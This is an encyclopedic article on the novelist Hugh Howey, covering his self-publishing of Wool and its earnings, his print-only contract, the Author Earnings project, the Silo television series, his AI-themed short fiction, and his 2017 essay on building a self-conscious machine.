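# Hugh Howey: his career, his books and his writing on artificial minds

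## Early jobs, first novels and the self-publishing of Wool

Hugh Howey (born 1975) is an American science fiction novelist whose self-published story *Wool* (2011) grew into the Silo novels and an Apple TV drama. He has also written about artificial minds for years, in short stories, a 2017 essay on building a self-conscious machine, and 2026 blog posts on AI consciousness and machine-written books. His views on AI attract attention partly because his fiction is well known and partly because he made his living doing work that AI systems have begun to do.

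### Boats, computers and bookstores

Howey grew up on a grain farm in Monroe, North Carolina, near Charlotte. Sources give the same year for his birth but different days. Locus' *Hugh Howey*, an interview in the science fiction trade magazine, gives 23 June, while BookWyrm's *Hugh Howey*, an author page on a site for readers, gives 5 April. The farm had two silos, which he climbed on and inside, and his family's beach house had a spiral staircase. He told Alicia Lutz, who profiled him for the College of Charleston, that he was sure the staircase had helped to put one at the centre of *Wool*. In Lightspeed's *Hugh Howey*, a 2013 interview, he said he did not know whether the silos had influenced him.

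Howey's first job after high school was repairing computers. In 1995 he moved to Charleston, South Carolina, to study physics at the college there. To save money he lived on *Xerxes*, a 27-foot sailboat that he and a friend had sailed down from Baltimore through 36 hours of heavy seas. He also sold books at a new Barnes & Noble, where he spent much of his pay, according to Charleston City Paper. He later switched to English, largely to take more classes with one professor, and never finished the degree.

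Accounts differ slightly on when he left college. Charleston City Paper reports that he sailed for the Bahamas in 1998 and found work there as a yacht captain. Lutz writes that Howey returned to the college twice, working on a boat bound for Hong Kong in between, and left for good in 2000 to work on a vessel in New York. He was aboard that vessel at the foot of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, and he traces the pitch-dark scenes in *Wool* to the minutes he spent below starting the engines.

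Penguin, one of his publishers, says he spent eight years working on boats, which would have ended around 2006 if the count starts with the Bahamas. Some of the yachts were over a hundred feet long, and he told Lightspeed that running one meant working as an electrician, mechanic and carpenter. He based the machinery of his underground city on their engine rooms. He also worked as a roofer, apparently after the boats, though that job is hard to date. His last job before writing full-time was at the Appalachian State University bookstore in Boone, North Carolina, where he earned $10 an hour.

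### The first novels

Howey had wanted to write a novel since he was twelve but had given up on every attempt after a few chapters. In *Hugh Howey Interview Part 1* (March 2012), he told Wecks that two things changed this. Reviewing for a book website got him into the habit of writing to a deadline every morning. Then, at a book conference, a novelist on a panel slapped the table and told the audience to stop talking about writing and write. Howey went home and started a book he knew he would finish.

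That book was *Molly Fyde and the Parsona Rescue*, a space adventure for young adults about a girl searching for her missing father. Howey planned to post it online for free, a chapter at a time, but friends who read the manuscript told him to try publishers first. Small presses showed interest within weeks of his sending query letters. He accepted a deal worth less than $1,000, according to *The million dollar e-book man* (2013), an interview in the New Zealand business paper NBR. The novel came out in 2009. Publishers Weekly's *Self-Made Bestseller Weighs Traditional Deals* (2012) names the press as Norlights, of Indiana, but Liptak's later history of the series, *Underground stories*, names Broad Reach. Norlights seems more likely to be correct, because Publishers Weekly spoke to Howey himself only three years after the novel came out.

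Howey turned down the press's offer of a contract for a second book. In 2012 he said this was mostly out of impatience, because he had watched the press at work and decided that he could do the page layout and marketing himself, and faster. He gave a fuller argument some years later in Kirkus Reviews' *Hugh Howey*. As a bookseller he had seen publishers put out one title after another and drop whatever did not sell at once. E-books and print on demand, where a printer makes each copy only after someone orders it, meant that a book need never go out of print. An author who kept the rights could keep promoting it for decades by cutting the price or giving copies away, which a publisher with other books to protect would not do. He also expected that with a publisher he would bring in most of the sales himself and keep only a fraction of the profit.

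That makes the choice sound more far-sighted than it did in 2012, when he told Wecks that he had expected to write in obscurity for the rest of his life. But a few months before *Wool* took off, he had argued on a writers' forum that authors would soon go directly to readers, and that agents would come looking for the ones whose books sold. He told Lightspeed that people there laughed at him, and that he had been thinking of other people's careers, not his own.

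Howey published three more Molly Fyde novels in 2009 and 2010, then *Half Way Home* (2010) and a novelette, *The Plagiarist* (2011). He liked to point out that he had needed nobody's permission to change series with *Half Way Home*. By his count in *About Hugh Howey*, *Wool* was his seventh published work.

### How Kindle Direct Publishing paid

Most of Howey's sales came through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's service for self-publishing e-books, which gives the author a share of each sale. Howey explained the steps to Wecks. The author registers an account, enters the title, author name and price, and uploads a cover image and the manuscript. The service converts a Microsoft Word file into an e-book, and a preview tool shows how it will look on a Kindle. The author then picks the foreign markets and clicks "Publish", and the book usually goes on sale within 24 hours. These steps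 are free, but the author is responsible for the editing, proofreading, cover and revisions, which in Howey's case took eight or nine rounds.

Authors could watch their sales as they happened, but they were paid months later. Their earnings per copy depended on the book's price. The standard rate was 35 percent of the list price. In June 2010, when the service was still called Digital Text Platform, Amazon added a second rate of 70 percent, after a delivery charge of 15 cents per megabyte, for books priced between $2.99 and $9.99. Amazon's *Starting today, authors and publishers can earn more royalties* (2010) gives the example of an $8.99 book with a typical file size, which would earn its author $3.15 at the 35 percent rate and $6.25 at the 70 percent rate.

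The first *Wool* story cost 99 cents, below the $2.99 minimum for Amazon's 70 percent royalty, so Howey earned 35 percent, or about 35 cents a copy. The collected edition cost $5.99 at first and qualified for the higher rate. After a delivery charge of 6 cents, Amazon's figure for a typical file, he earned 70 percent of the remaining $5.93, or about $4.15 a copy, which was about twelve times what he earned from the story.

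The collected edition also suited both sides better than the separate parts did. NBR gives the price of the fifth part as $2.99. If the other four cost 99 cents each, a reader who bought all five separately paid $6.95, of which Howey received about $3.44. The collected edition saved that reader 96 cents and paid him some 70 cents more. (Publishers Weekly has all five parts at 99 cents in April 2012, in which case the full set brought him only $1.73.)

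In MetaFilter's *Maybe I should finally mention WOOL* (2012), a forum thread that he joined, Howey explained that the lower royalty rate pushed independent authors to raise their prices to $2.99. He had submitted the first story to Kindle Singles, a programme for short works chosen by Amazon's editors, where Amazon paid 70 percent even at 99 cents. He wrote that acceptance might decide whether he had a career as a writer or would be looking for another job in a year.

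### Wool

Howey got the idea for *Wool* after he gave up sailing and settled in Virginia. He had sailed to Cuba, Haiti and Guatemala and seen poor places where children played football and people laughed over coffee. In Virginia he watched 24-hour news, which made the world seem like nothing but explosions. He wondered what would happen to people who saw the world only through a screen.

In the story, the surface of the earth is poisonous and a whole society lives in a silo 144 levels deep, with one image of the dead landscape above. The silo's sheriff, Holston, asks to go outside, which is the worst crime. As punishment, offenders are sent outside, where they clean the sensors with a pad of wool and die.

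Howey had a longer novel in mind but no time to write it, so he wrote a short piece of about 12,500 words. He worked before dawn in a home office eight feet square, and at lunch in the bookstore's storage room. He put the story on sale in July 2011 and went back to his other books without even linking to it from his website. By October it was selling dozens of copies a day, and on the last night of the month he stayed up refreshing his sales page to see whether it would reach a thousand sales.

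Readers were asking for the rest of the story, but Howey hadn't written any more. Some wrote their Amazon reviews as letters to him, and he replied underneath that he was working on it. He dropped the book he had planned for National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to draft a novel in November, and wrote more *Wool* instead. The first story was complete in itself, but from the second onward he plotted the saga through to its end.

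According to NBR, the second part appeared in November, two more in December, and the last in January 2012 together with the collected edition, the *Wool Omnibus*. The MetaFilter thread, from mid-January, gives a schedule a few weeks later, with the fifth part due on 8 February. The table shows sales, chart positions and income for the first year. Its last row draws on Randall's *How Hugh Howey Turned His Self-Published Story “Wool” Into a Success*, and one of the figures for May comes from Wired via Self-Publishing Review.

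| Month | Copies of *Wool* titles | Kindle science fiction chart | Howey's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 1,018 (Wecks); 1,014 (MetaFilter) | No. 92 | about $350, at 35 cents a copy |
| November 2011 | about 3,000 | No. 6 | |
| December 2011 | nearly 10,000 (NBR) | No. 2 | |
| January 2012 | 23,000, all editions (NBR) | four parts in the top 20 | $19,000 from all his fiction (Publishers Weekly) |
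| February 2012 | | | $50,000 |
| March 2012 | | six of the top ten (Wecks) | $70,000 |
| May 2012 | | | $120,000 (NBR); $130,000 (Self-Publishing Review) |
| Summer 2012 | 20,000–30,000 a month | | $150,000 a month (Randall) |

The number of copies Howey sold hardly changed between January and the summer, but his income rose about eightfold. In January he earned at most 83 cents per copy, so nearly all sales must have been cheap single parts. By the summer he earned $5 or more per copy, which is more than he made on the *Omnibus* at $5.99. Either he had already raised its price (it was $9.99 by March 2013) or his other books were adding to his income. The royalty threshold seems to have increased his income more than any growth in readership did.

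His sales totals are less certain. Publishers Weekly reported in April 2012 that he had sold nearly 140,000 copies that year alone, yet in March he had told Wecks that sales of all his e-books together had just passed 100,000. The three monthly incomes in the Publishers Weekly article add up to $139,000, so someone may have mistaken dollars for copies. A year later the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Isegoria's *Sci-Fi’s Underground Hit* (2013), reported that *Wool* had sold more than half a million copies and earned over $1 million in royalties. That same month, his publisher's publicist gave a figure of 350,000 e-books in Publishers Weekly's *This Week's Bestsellers* (2013).

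In *A Stranger Year*, Howey writes that he left the bookstore a week or two after the *Omnibus* came out. At the time he had no agent, no film deal and no place on a bestseller list, and his cheap titles were earning just enough to replace his wage. An agent contacted him in February 2012, the *Omnibus* reached the New York Times e-book list that summer, and the print contract with Simon & Schuster came later. Several profiles instead say he left once he was making an enormous amount of money.

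### Luck and method

In early November 2011, before interviewers were asking about his success, Howey wrote a post trying to work out why *Wool* was selling. *Maybe I should finally mention WOOL* is good evidence for luck because it rules out most of the usual explanations. He had priced other books at 99 cents, and most of them had good reviews. He had promoted his novels hard, to little effect, while *Wool*, the one work he had never mentioned, stood at number 20 in Kindle science fiction. He had not tried a short, bleak, post-apocalyptic story before, and he published this one while *The Hunger Games* was selling widely. Two of the readers who replied to the post had found *Wool* because Amazon recommended it to people who liked *The Hunger Games*.

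Howey's methods could not have produced the first thousand sales, but they help to explain how those sales grew to 23,000 a month instead of fading, as he kept expecting them to. He had a second part out within weeks of noticing the demand, where a traditional publisher would have needed about a year. The parts shared a title, and once several of them were on the same chart, each one drew attention to the others. He told Wecks that a single book is a tree in the forest. He also had eight or nine titles on sale by then, so a reader who liked one could buy another the same evening.

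In *Back Story*, a March 2013 column, Howey attributed his success to having "punched a lot of tickets", by which he meant that he had written a great deal, in several genres, and left all of it on sale. He granted that this was probably reasoning after the fact. It fits his career well enough, since his hit followed half a dozen little-noticed books, but it doesn't show the odds of such a hit. According to the Wall Street Journal, by early 2013 four independent authors had sold more than a million Kindle copies and 23 had sold more than 250,000. Howey still urged nearly everyone to self-publish, but he warned in *Luck and Lottery* that it was no gold rush and that most writers would never make a living at it. He argued that traditional publishing failed even more people, whom nobody counted.

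The luck Howey mentions most often is his timing. He finished his first novel in 2009, two years after Amazon released the Kindle. In *The End of an Era*, a post of 31 July 2026, Howey (2026) called this "dumb luck", without which he would have written for love but probably never for a living. The post is mostly about machine-written books, and was prompted by the thought that his career had fallen in a short period when stories "could be published cheaply but not written cheaply". Before 2007, a writer could labour over a manuscript, then spend years collecting rejections or pay to print boxes of books that stayed in the garage. Now books can be written cheaply too, and he thinks readers will doubt every new author.

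Howey first puts the window at twenty years and then shortens it to ten, from about 2014, when self-publishing became respectable, to about 2024, when AI tools made machine writing workable. By the shorter count, *Wool* came out three years too early, while the stigma against self-publishing was still strong, but also before many other writers had begun self-publishing. In 2013 he had told Randall that if he were starting ten years later, his stories might not be good enough to compete, by which he meant with other people rather than AI.

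## Book contracts, later novels and the television series

When the literary agent Kristin Nelson wrote to Howey in early 2012, he warned her that he would probably never sell *Wool* to a publisher. Nelson answered that she wasn't sure he should, but that it would be fun to find out what publishers were willing to do. She also advised him to continue self-publishing, keep the 15 percent an agent would normally take, and let her sell the book abroad and in Hollywood, Howey later told Ponzo (2025) in *5 Questions with SILO & Beacon 23 creator Hugh Howey*.

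### The print-only contract

Howey described three rounds of offers in *The Making of a Deal*, a HuffPost column he wrote the day before *Wool* reached American bookshops in March 2013. In the first round, publishers offered six-figure advances (money paid up front and then recovered from the author's royalties), but Simon & Schuster made no offer. Howey declined the offers, which came with plans that included changing the title and taking the book off Amazon for about six months before relaunching it.

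A few months later, *Wool* was on the New York Times bestseller list, and Howey flew to New York to meet four large publishers. The journalist Dave Cullen, who came to Howey's evening with readers, offered to mention him to Jonathan Karp, the head of Simon & Schuster. By coincidence, one of Karp's editors finished reading *Wool* for pleasure that same night. Howey also stopped at Karp's office on his way to the airport. The other publishers had shown him cover designs and marketing plans, but Karp and his editor asked what he was looking for.

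Howey wanted a print-only contract, in which the publisher buys the right to sell paper copies and the author keeps the e-book rights. Publishers refused because they could see from their own accounts that sales were moving to e-books. One publisher made him an offer so good that he accepted it, but the publisher then withdrew it because it broke company policy. He also proposed licensing the book for a fixed number of years, as his foreign contracts did, but no publisher agreed to that either.

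In the third round, late in 2012, two publishers each offered him at least $1 million. Both made concessions they had refused before, but he turned both offers down. Simon & Schuster then offered a reported sum of about $500,000 for only the print rights in the United States and Canada.

Howey kept the e-book, audio and foreign rights. In *Luddites, Rejoice!*, his announcement of the deal, he added that no clause limited what he could write or how quickly he could publish it, and that e-book prices would not change. The company agreed to release a paperback for bookshops and a hardback for libraries at the same time, which he had wanted since he was a bookseller.

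Simon & Schuster described the contract as less novel than the press did. In GeekDad's *Ebook Success Hugh Howey Sells Print Rights to Wool* (2012), the publisher's spokeswoman Julia Prosser called it "a modern twist on the old paperback license", which dates from when publishers often bought and sold paperback rights separately. Publishers Lunch, a trade newsletter, reported that the company had also agreed in 2011 to distribute print books for another successful self-published author.

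### What the refusal cost him

Howey was earning $120,000 a month around May 2012, according to NBR, and by Randall's account this reached $150,000 that summer. The table shows how long he would have needed to earn $1 million at these rates. The last column shows the same for $500,000, roughly the amount he gave up by taking the smaller advance.

| Monthly income | Months to earn $1 million | Months to earn $500,000 |
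|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| $120,000 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| $150,000 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

These are probably underestimates, because the monthly figures seem to include his other books, which he could have kept selling under most contracts. If *Wool* brought in only half the money, he needed seven to ten months to make up the $500,000.

A conventional contract would also have paid him royalties on e-books, but only after the publisher had recovered its advance, and at a much lower rate, usually 25 percent of what the publisher received. On a $5.99 e-book, if Amazon passed on 70 percent of the price, Howey's share would have been about $1.05, compared with the $4.15 he earned by selling it himself. He feared that a publisher might double the price, which would have raised his share to $2.10, still only about half of what he was making.

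The danger was that sales would collapse. If his e-book income started at $120,000 a month and then fell by the same percentage every month, his total future income would be $120,000 divided by the monthly rate of decline. At a 10 percent decline, he would earn $1.2 million, more than twice what he had given up. At 50 percent, he would earn $240,000, and refusing the larger advance would have cost him about $260,000. He would come out ahead as long as the decline stayed below 24 percent a month.

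Howey wrote that he did not want to give up "a known living wage for an unknown jackpot", although the advance was guaranteed and his monthly income was not. In a 2016 HuffPost interview, *Bestselling Author Hugh Howey on Life, Books and Success*, he said that for several years he had assumed each month's income from writing would be his last. If he believed that and cared mainly about security, he should have taken the million dollars.

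Howey's explanations differ. In 2013 he wrote that money wasn't the reason and that he wanted a contract that treated him as a partner. In a 2020 interview with Publishers Weekly, he said he had made his early publishing decisions mainly to maximise his income, so that he could afford to keep writing. Both may be true. He was already earning more than he needed, so he could afford to hold out for better terms, and those terms also paid best if the book kept selling.

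The fixed-term licence that publishers rejected in 2012 may have proved as valuable as the e-book rights. Howey told Ponzo that all his book deals expire, most of them after three to five years, and that he has sold the rights to the Silo series four times, each time for more money. One of these deals, made more than a decade after he wrote *Wool*, was worth seven figures. The Simon & Schuster contract must also have ended, because Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published all three Silo novels in 2020, both in print and as e-books. Howey thus let a mainstream publisher sell his e-books when he was financially secure and wanted to reach readers who had never heard of the series.

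### Author Earnings

In February 2014 Howey and an anonymous programmer known as Data Guy launched Author Earnings, a website that published estimates of what authors made from e-books. The site's first report found that self-published writers earned more from e-books overall than writers signed to the five biggest publishers, according to MPR News' *Yes, unknown authors are really making a living self-publishing* (2014).

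Data Guy's software collected sales ranks from Amazon's bestseller lists. He converted each rank into an estimated number of daily sales, using figures that authors had shared for their own books. He then calculated the author's share of the money and added up the results by type of publisher. For a traditionally published e-book, he assumed that Amazon kept 20 percent of the selling price and that the author got 25 percent of the rest. A $10 e-book from a large publisher would earn its author $2, while a self-published one at $4 would earn $2.80. Self-published authors could therefore lead in total earnings even if readers spent much more on other books.

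Michael Cader, the founder of Publishers Lunch, objected that Howey and his partner had scanned the lists only briefly and made "unsupportable" claims about yearly earnings. He also pointed out that Amazon controls its bestseller lists and uses them to sell books. Dana Beth Weinberg, whose analysis appears in Gizmodo's *Most Amazon bestselling authors aren’t making minimum wage*, argued that the data did not represent self-published authors as a whole. Good e-Reader reported that the editor of The Bookseller, a British trade magazine, recommended "a large pinch of salt" because nobody knew who Data Guy was. Coker (2014), who ran the self-publishing platform Smashwords, replied that critics of the statistics were missing the point.

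The most common criticism was that the reports left out advances. In *Data Guy on the Author Earnings Methodology*, Howey reposted his partner's reply that an advance is only a loan against future royalties for 99.9 percent of traditionally published authors. His partner argued that only a handful of the biggest names receive more than their books earn.

This is a weak answer, because authors normally keep an advance even when the book doesn't earn it back. If a publisher pays a $10,000 advance and the book earns $4,000 in royalties, the author has made $10,000, but Author Earnings counts only $4,000. Data Guy gave no evidence for his 99.9 percent, and one of Howey's supporters, commenting under the post, recalled reports that about seven in ten print books never earned out. William Ockham, another contributor, made a better case by noting that some of the large publishers' e-book income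 came from titles first published before 2011, which had long since earned out.

Data Guy had a stronger reply to critics who said he underestimated what traditionally published authors earned because Amazon sold many publishers' e-books at a loss. He reran the numbers as if Amazon kept nothing from traditionally published books. Self-published authors still received 34 percent of the earnings, against 41 percent for authors at the five largest houses. The test shows that self-publishing had become a big part of the market under almost any assumption. A later report, quoted by Book Business, put independent authors at 44 percent and traditionally published ones at 43 percent, a difference too small for this kind of estimate to settle who was ahead.

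Howey defended the reports by saying that the spreadsheets were public and that anyone with a browser and enough patience could collect the same data. He accused the main critics of selling worse data at high prices. In the 2016 interview he called the conclusions "incontrovertible" and said they showed that authors did better to publish independently than to look for an agent. The reports could not show this because they measured how much money went to each group, but not how many people had tried each route and earned nothing. Howey pointed out that the figures omitted manuscripts that agents and publishers had rejected. They also omitted self-published books that sold too few copies to reach a list.

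The project became a business in 2018, when Data Guy's January report linked to BookStat, a new data service. According to The New Publishing Standard, discussion of the report soon turned into an argument over whether he was selling independent authors' sales information to corporate publishers.

### Writers who followed him

Howey also let other writers sell stories set in the world of *Wool*. In 2013 he licensed it to Kindle Worlds, an Amazon programme that let fans sell fiction based on certain series. By the time Amazon closed the programme in 2018, writers had published 122 Silo stories there, the third most of any series. Fredric Shernoff, who contributed to the 2014 anthology *Wool Gathering*, told Publishers Weekly that Howey had supported his work and helped remove the stigma around self-publishing.

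Several of these writers found readers of their own, but none matched the success of *Wool*. Howey's contract was easier to repeat, and the novelist Colleen Hoover soon made her own print-only deal with Simon & Schuster. In *Sensing a trend…*, Howey called her deal a bigger development than his because it "signals a trend rather than an anecdote". Both authors already had large readerships when they signed. Howey could refuse two seven-figure offers because he was earning six figures a month without a publisher, a position very few writers have ever been in.

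### The Silo, Sand and Beacon 23 books

*Wool* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from separately published stories, in this case the original short story and four novellas. *Shift* (2013) joins three more novellas and goes back to the time before the silos to explain who built them and why. *Dust* (2013), written as a single novel, brings the two storylines together. Across the trilogy, the people of the silo know the outside world only through a screen, and their rulers decide what they may learn about it and about their own past. Howey compared this to Plato's cave, where prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for reality, but told Litro's *After the Apocalypse* that the shadows in his version are "all sinister". He was writing during the Arab Spring and the Occupy Wall Street protests, and told the public radio station WYSU (2013) that *Wool* "was written in the shadow of that". He thought the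 later leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency made the book look somewhat prescient.

Publishing in parts gave Howey free publicity, because Amazon emailed people who had bought the first *Wool* story whenever another came out. He used the form again for *Sand* (2014), five novellas about a family in a world buried under dunes, where divers swim down through the sand to salvage what they can from lost cities. The sequel, *Across the Sand*, followed in 2022, and in May 2025 Howey was working on a third and final book.

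*Beacon 23* (2015) is a novel assembled from five short stories set in a lighthouse in space. Its keeper is a damaged war veteran who thinks he will recover if he is left alone. Isolation makes him worse, and Howey told HuffPost that the keeper's problems begin "coming back to haunt him". Howey also wrote three short stories set in the Silo world and later included them in his collection *Machine Learning*.

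### From film option to television

In May 2012, after three studios had bid for *Wool*, 20th Century Fox took an option on it, which gave the studio the exclusive right to develop a film for a limited time. Ridley Scott, the director of *Alien*, and the screenwriter Steven Zaillian were to produce. The film was never made, and it had probably stalled by July 2018, when the cable network AMC announced a television version. That was months before Disney completed its takeover of Fox, which is often given as the reason the film wasn't made.

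Graham Yost, who eventually created the series, told Dean in *The Joy of Figuring Out the Story with ‘Silo’ Creator* that many people wanted the rights once they realised the story suited television better than film. He tried to get the rights while working with Sony, but Sony lost out. In May 2021 Apple announced a series with Yost as writer and Rebecca Ferguson as an executive producer and the star, playing the engineer Juliette Nichols. AMC's studio stayed on as a producer.

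The first season of *Silo* began on 5 May 2023 and the second on 15 November 2024. In December 2024 Apple ordered two more seasons. The third ran for ten episodes, from 3 July to 4 September 2026. On the day it ended, Apple announced in a press release that the fourth and final season would begin on 9 July 2027 (reprinted by The Futon Critic as *Apple TV's Hit Drama "Silo" to Return for Fourth and Final Season*, 2026).

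Howey is an executive producer of the series. He told Ponzo that his job was "mostly to stay out of the way". He gives notes on scripts, and he thinks some of his notes have improved the show. He also joined the first writers' room, where the team planned the seasons and worked out how to adapt the books. According to Inverse, Yost consults him about changes. Howey has appeared on screen twice, in a crowd in the first season's finale and as a mine worker in the third season (Meenan, 2026, *Silo Author Hugh Howey Has Two Cameos In The Apple TV Series*).

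The third season departs furthest from the books. *Shift* leaves Juliette out for long stretches, and Yost did not want to make a season almost without Ferguson, so he alternated between the story of how the silos began and scenes in which Juliette has lost her memory, which does not happen in the novels. He also changed the congressman at the centre of *Shift*. In the book, Donald Keene is an architect who designs the silos without fully understanding their purpose. On television he is Daniel Keene, who does not design the silos and discovers the conspiracy gradually, so he carries much less of the guilt.

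Some readers disliked this, and when one complained about the new name in a Facebook fan group, Howey defended the change, according to Sousa's *Autor de Silo defende mudanças drásticas na 3ª temporada após revolta dos fãs* (2026). Miscelana's *Silo Changes the Books and Hugh Howey Says the Series Is Improving His Story* (2026) quotes him as calling it "an improvement over the books". He explained that the writers did not want Daniel to participate willingly in so much of the project, and that this was crucial to what happens to the character.

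Howey helps to produce the series and it sells his books, so his specific comments about it are more useful than his general praise. In an online question session after the second season, he said the show's costumes were more interesting than the coveralls he had given each profession, which he called "very sci-fi tropey" (Mathai, 2026, *Silo Writer Hugh Howey Thinks The Apple TV Series Does One Thing*). He has also said he wishes the series had kept paper as rare and almost sacred as it is in the novels. In 2020 he told Publishers Weekly that television would let the writers "expand the story rather than truncate it". He was only partly right, because the third season adds much new material but also merges or drops characters and events from *Shift*. Howey has said that adapting the whole book would have taken extra seasons and many more characters and locations.

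Producers announced a television adaptation of *Beacon 23* in 2018 and began filming in 2022. The series started on the streaming service MGM+ in November 2023. A series based on *Sand* was in pre-production in May 2025, though Howey cautioned that "these things rarely go all the way".

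## His stories about machines and the 2017 essay on a self-conscious machine

Howey was writing about machine minds before *Wool*. In *Half Way Home* (2010), ships controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) grow human colonists in vats and educate them until they are thirty. If a planet is unsuitable, the AI destroys the colony. In the novel it begins to do so, ejecting 500 half-grown colonists and setting the ship on fire, then changes its mind and lets 60 teenagers live, according to Cannonball Read's *A sci fi adventure on the evils of imperialism* (2014). One faction of the survivors then forces the rest to meet the AI's timetable for a mysterious project, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Half Way Home*.

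### The short stories

Most of his AI fiction is shorter. "Executable", from the 2014 anthology *Robot Uprisings*, describes a machine revolt that starts with a robot vacuum cleaner. In "Glitch" (2014), engineers build a robot to fight other robots in an arena, and the US military research agency DARPA buys their innovations for its war machines. Then the robot resists fighting. Tertulia Moderna's *Machine Learning (2017)* (2018) points out that both stories, and the two grouped with them in Howey's collection *Machine Learning*, are about the moment when an AI becomes more than its designers expected.

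The narrator of the title story, *Machine Learning* (online at Lightspeed), is an AI that has used thousands of robot bodies to build an elevator into space. Its designers gave the robots pain so they would not wreck their joints, and a fear of falling so they would hold on. The robot that strung the first thread dropped to Earth 782 times. When that robot was no longer useful, the AI had to order it to let go and burn up, with its fear still switched on. Eighteen machines have been lost, at a cost of about $400 million each. Because of the pain and fear its designers built in, the AI designs a robot to cut the elevator, which comes down while politicians are cutting a ribbon and taking the credit.

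Two linked stories follow Melanie, a lawyer, and Daniel, who is evidently a machine. In the later one, "WHILE (u > i) i- -;", Daniel gradually adds faults to his own body and mind so that he can age alongside her, according to Fantasy Literature's *Machine Learning by Hugh Howey*. The title is a line of code that lowers *i* for as long as *u* is larger, and the loop never ends because lowering *i* only widens the gap. In his 2017 essay, Howey returned to the idea of making a machine more human by making it worse.

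Howey noticed how often he wrote about AI only when his editor had him collect his stories. In *Why I Write About AI*, a June 2016 post, he listed six AI stories and just one about aliens (a reader reminded him of a second). He didn't think people would ever meet aliens, but he was sure they would talk to minds they had made. He expected "strong" AI within 50 to 100 years and thought it would not go to war with people, but would know them so well that they would feel ashamed. Gabbler recounts in *Gods in Our Machines* that Howey argued in a post that August, "Like Unto Children", that robots would be like our children and that we should welcome them.

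In *Humans Need Not Apply*, a post apparently from 2014, Howey predicted that computers would write novels, though not in his lifetime. He expected them first to move a human author's story to each reader's home town, then to write single scenes such as bar fights, and finally to create plots. He later judged that machine writing had become workable in about 2024.

### From Wayfinding to the essay

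In 2015, while preparing to sail round the world, Howey began publishing *Wayfinding*, a series of short self-help books that included stories from his voyages. He wrote in *The Wayfinding Series* that these were the books he had always dreamed of writing and that he was not an expert in anything. He drew on mindfulness and on evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the advantages they gave our ancestors. According to the publisher's description, *Wayfinding Part 5* (2015), subtitled *Consciousness and Subconsciousness*, explains how consciousness formed, perhaps "for a different purpose entirely".

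That was probably an early version of the essay's main idea. A reader who commented on the essay recognised the notion of a "gossiping agent predictor turned inward" from *Wayfinding*. Howey's reading is also consistent with this. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Hugh Howey* (2019), he named Steven Pinker and Richard Dawkins, both popular writers on evolution, among his favourites and influences. He also said that his novel *I, Zombie* explores his disbelief in free will.

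Wired magazine published Howey's essay *How to Build a Self-Conscious Machine* in October 2017, the month his story collection *Machine Learning* came out. In the essay, he mentions the coming collection and two of its stories. He also put the essay on his website, where the title continues "(And Why It's Probably a Silly Idea)".

### The blueprint and the argument for it

In *How to Build a Self-Conscious Machine*, Howey says such a machine needs three components: a body that responds to its surroundings, a way to use language, and a separate part that watches the rest of the machine and makes up stories about what it is doing. These stories must usually be wrong. He thought engineers already had the first two components and could easily add the third, but that nobody had a good reason to.

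His argument starts from theory of mind, the ability to guess what another creature thinks, wants or will do. For example, Sue might wonder what Juan is thinking, then what he thinks of her, then what he thinks Josette thinks about Tom. Howey argues that this ability takes up most of the brain's higher-level processing because it is so valuable to animals that live in groups.

He then describes the brain as a collection of modules that each do one job and communicate little with the others. He compares it to Washington, DC, with its separate buildings and constant infighting. One of his examples is seasickness. When the eyes and the inner ear send conflicting signals about motion, one module reacts as if the body had swallowed poison, and the sailor vomits despite knowing there is no poison. Howey had noticed that his own seasickness almost vanished while he had a job to do on the boat, then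 came back when he lay down.

Howey combines these two ideas to explain self-consciousness. He argues that people cannot switch off their theory of mind or apply it only to others, so they also watch what their own hands and feet do and invent reasons for it. These reasons are "almost always wrong" because people have little access to the modules that caused the behaviour and their egos bias them toward flattering answers. Language then compresses the output of many modules into a single stream, which makes a person feel like one mind. On this view, self-consciousness is a by-product of two useful abilities and has no purpose of its own.

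### The self-driving car

Howey's imaginary machine is a self-driving car. A system of sensors around a city first learns to explain what other cars are doing: one is going to the grocery store because "it is hungry", and another swerved because it saw a Chevrolet coming. Engineers then point the system at the car itself, but hide from it the satnav's destination and the owner's text messages.

They also make the car stubborn. It accepts a first explanation that is about 50 percent likely, but a replacement must be 75 percent likely. Every day the car stops at a petrol station and plugs in, although its battery is at 85 percent. It concludes that it is being careful, but it actually stops so that its owner can go inside and eat a microwaved gordita and fries. Later, it explains repeated trips to the hospital as routine check-ups, but its owner has heart failure.

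Suppose the car gives the snack explanation a likelihood of 60 percent. If there are only two candidates, its own story has fallen to 40 percent, but the car keeps that story because 60 is below the 75 percent needed to switch. Howey's car therefore switches only when the rival is three times as likely as its own story, whereas an unbiased machine would switch as soon as the rival passed 50 percent.

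The rule slows the car's learning but doesn't stop it. If the two explanations start out equally likely and each visit makes the snack explanation 1.2 times as likely relative to the other, its probability is 59 percent after two visits and just under 75 percent after six. It passes 75 percent on the seventh, and the car changes its mind. The engineers can keep the car wrong permanently only by hiding the evidence, so its built-in ignorance matters more than its stubbornness.

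### How good is the evidence?

Howey supports his claim about false explanations with three kinds of experiment, without naming any researchers. One involves patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. In his version, one eye sees a rake and the other a pile of snow. The patient says that the snow calls for a rake, then gives a convoluted justification for the answer.

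Howey's example resembles a famous test from the 1970s by the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux. They showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on his right, visible only to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech. On his left, visible only to the other half, they showed a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Howey gets the tool wrong, and each eye actually sends signals to both halves of the brain, but he is right about the main point, which is that the patient was confabulating, or giving a sincere but false explanation of his own behaviour.

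The brain-scan example is weaker. Howey writes that researchers can tell which button people will press before they claim to have chosen. In the best-known study of this kind, Soon and colleagues in 2008 predicted a choice between two buttons up to ten seconds ahead, but with only about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 2012 Lages and Jaworska showed that a person's previous choices could give similar accuracy without a scan. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the decision began before the person noticed it, which doesn't make the person's reason for it false.

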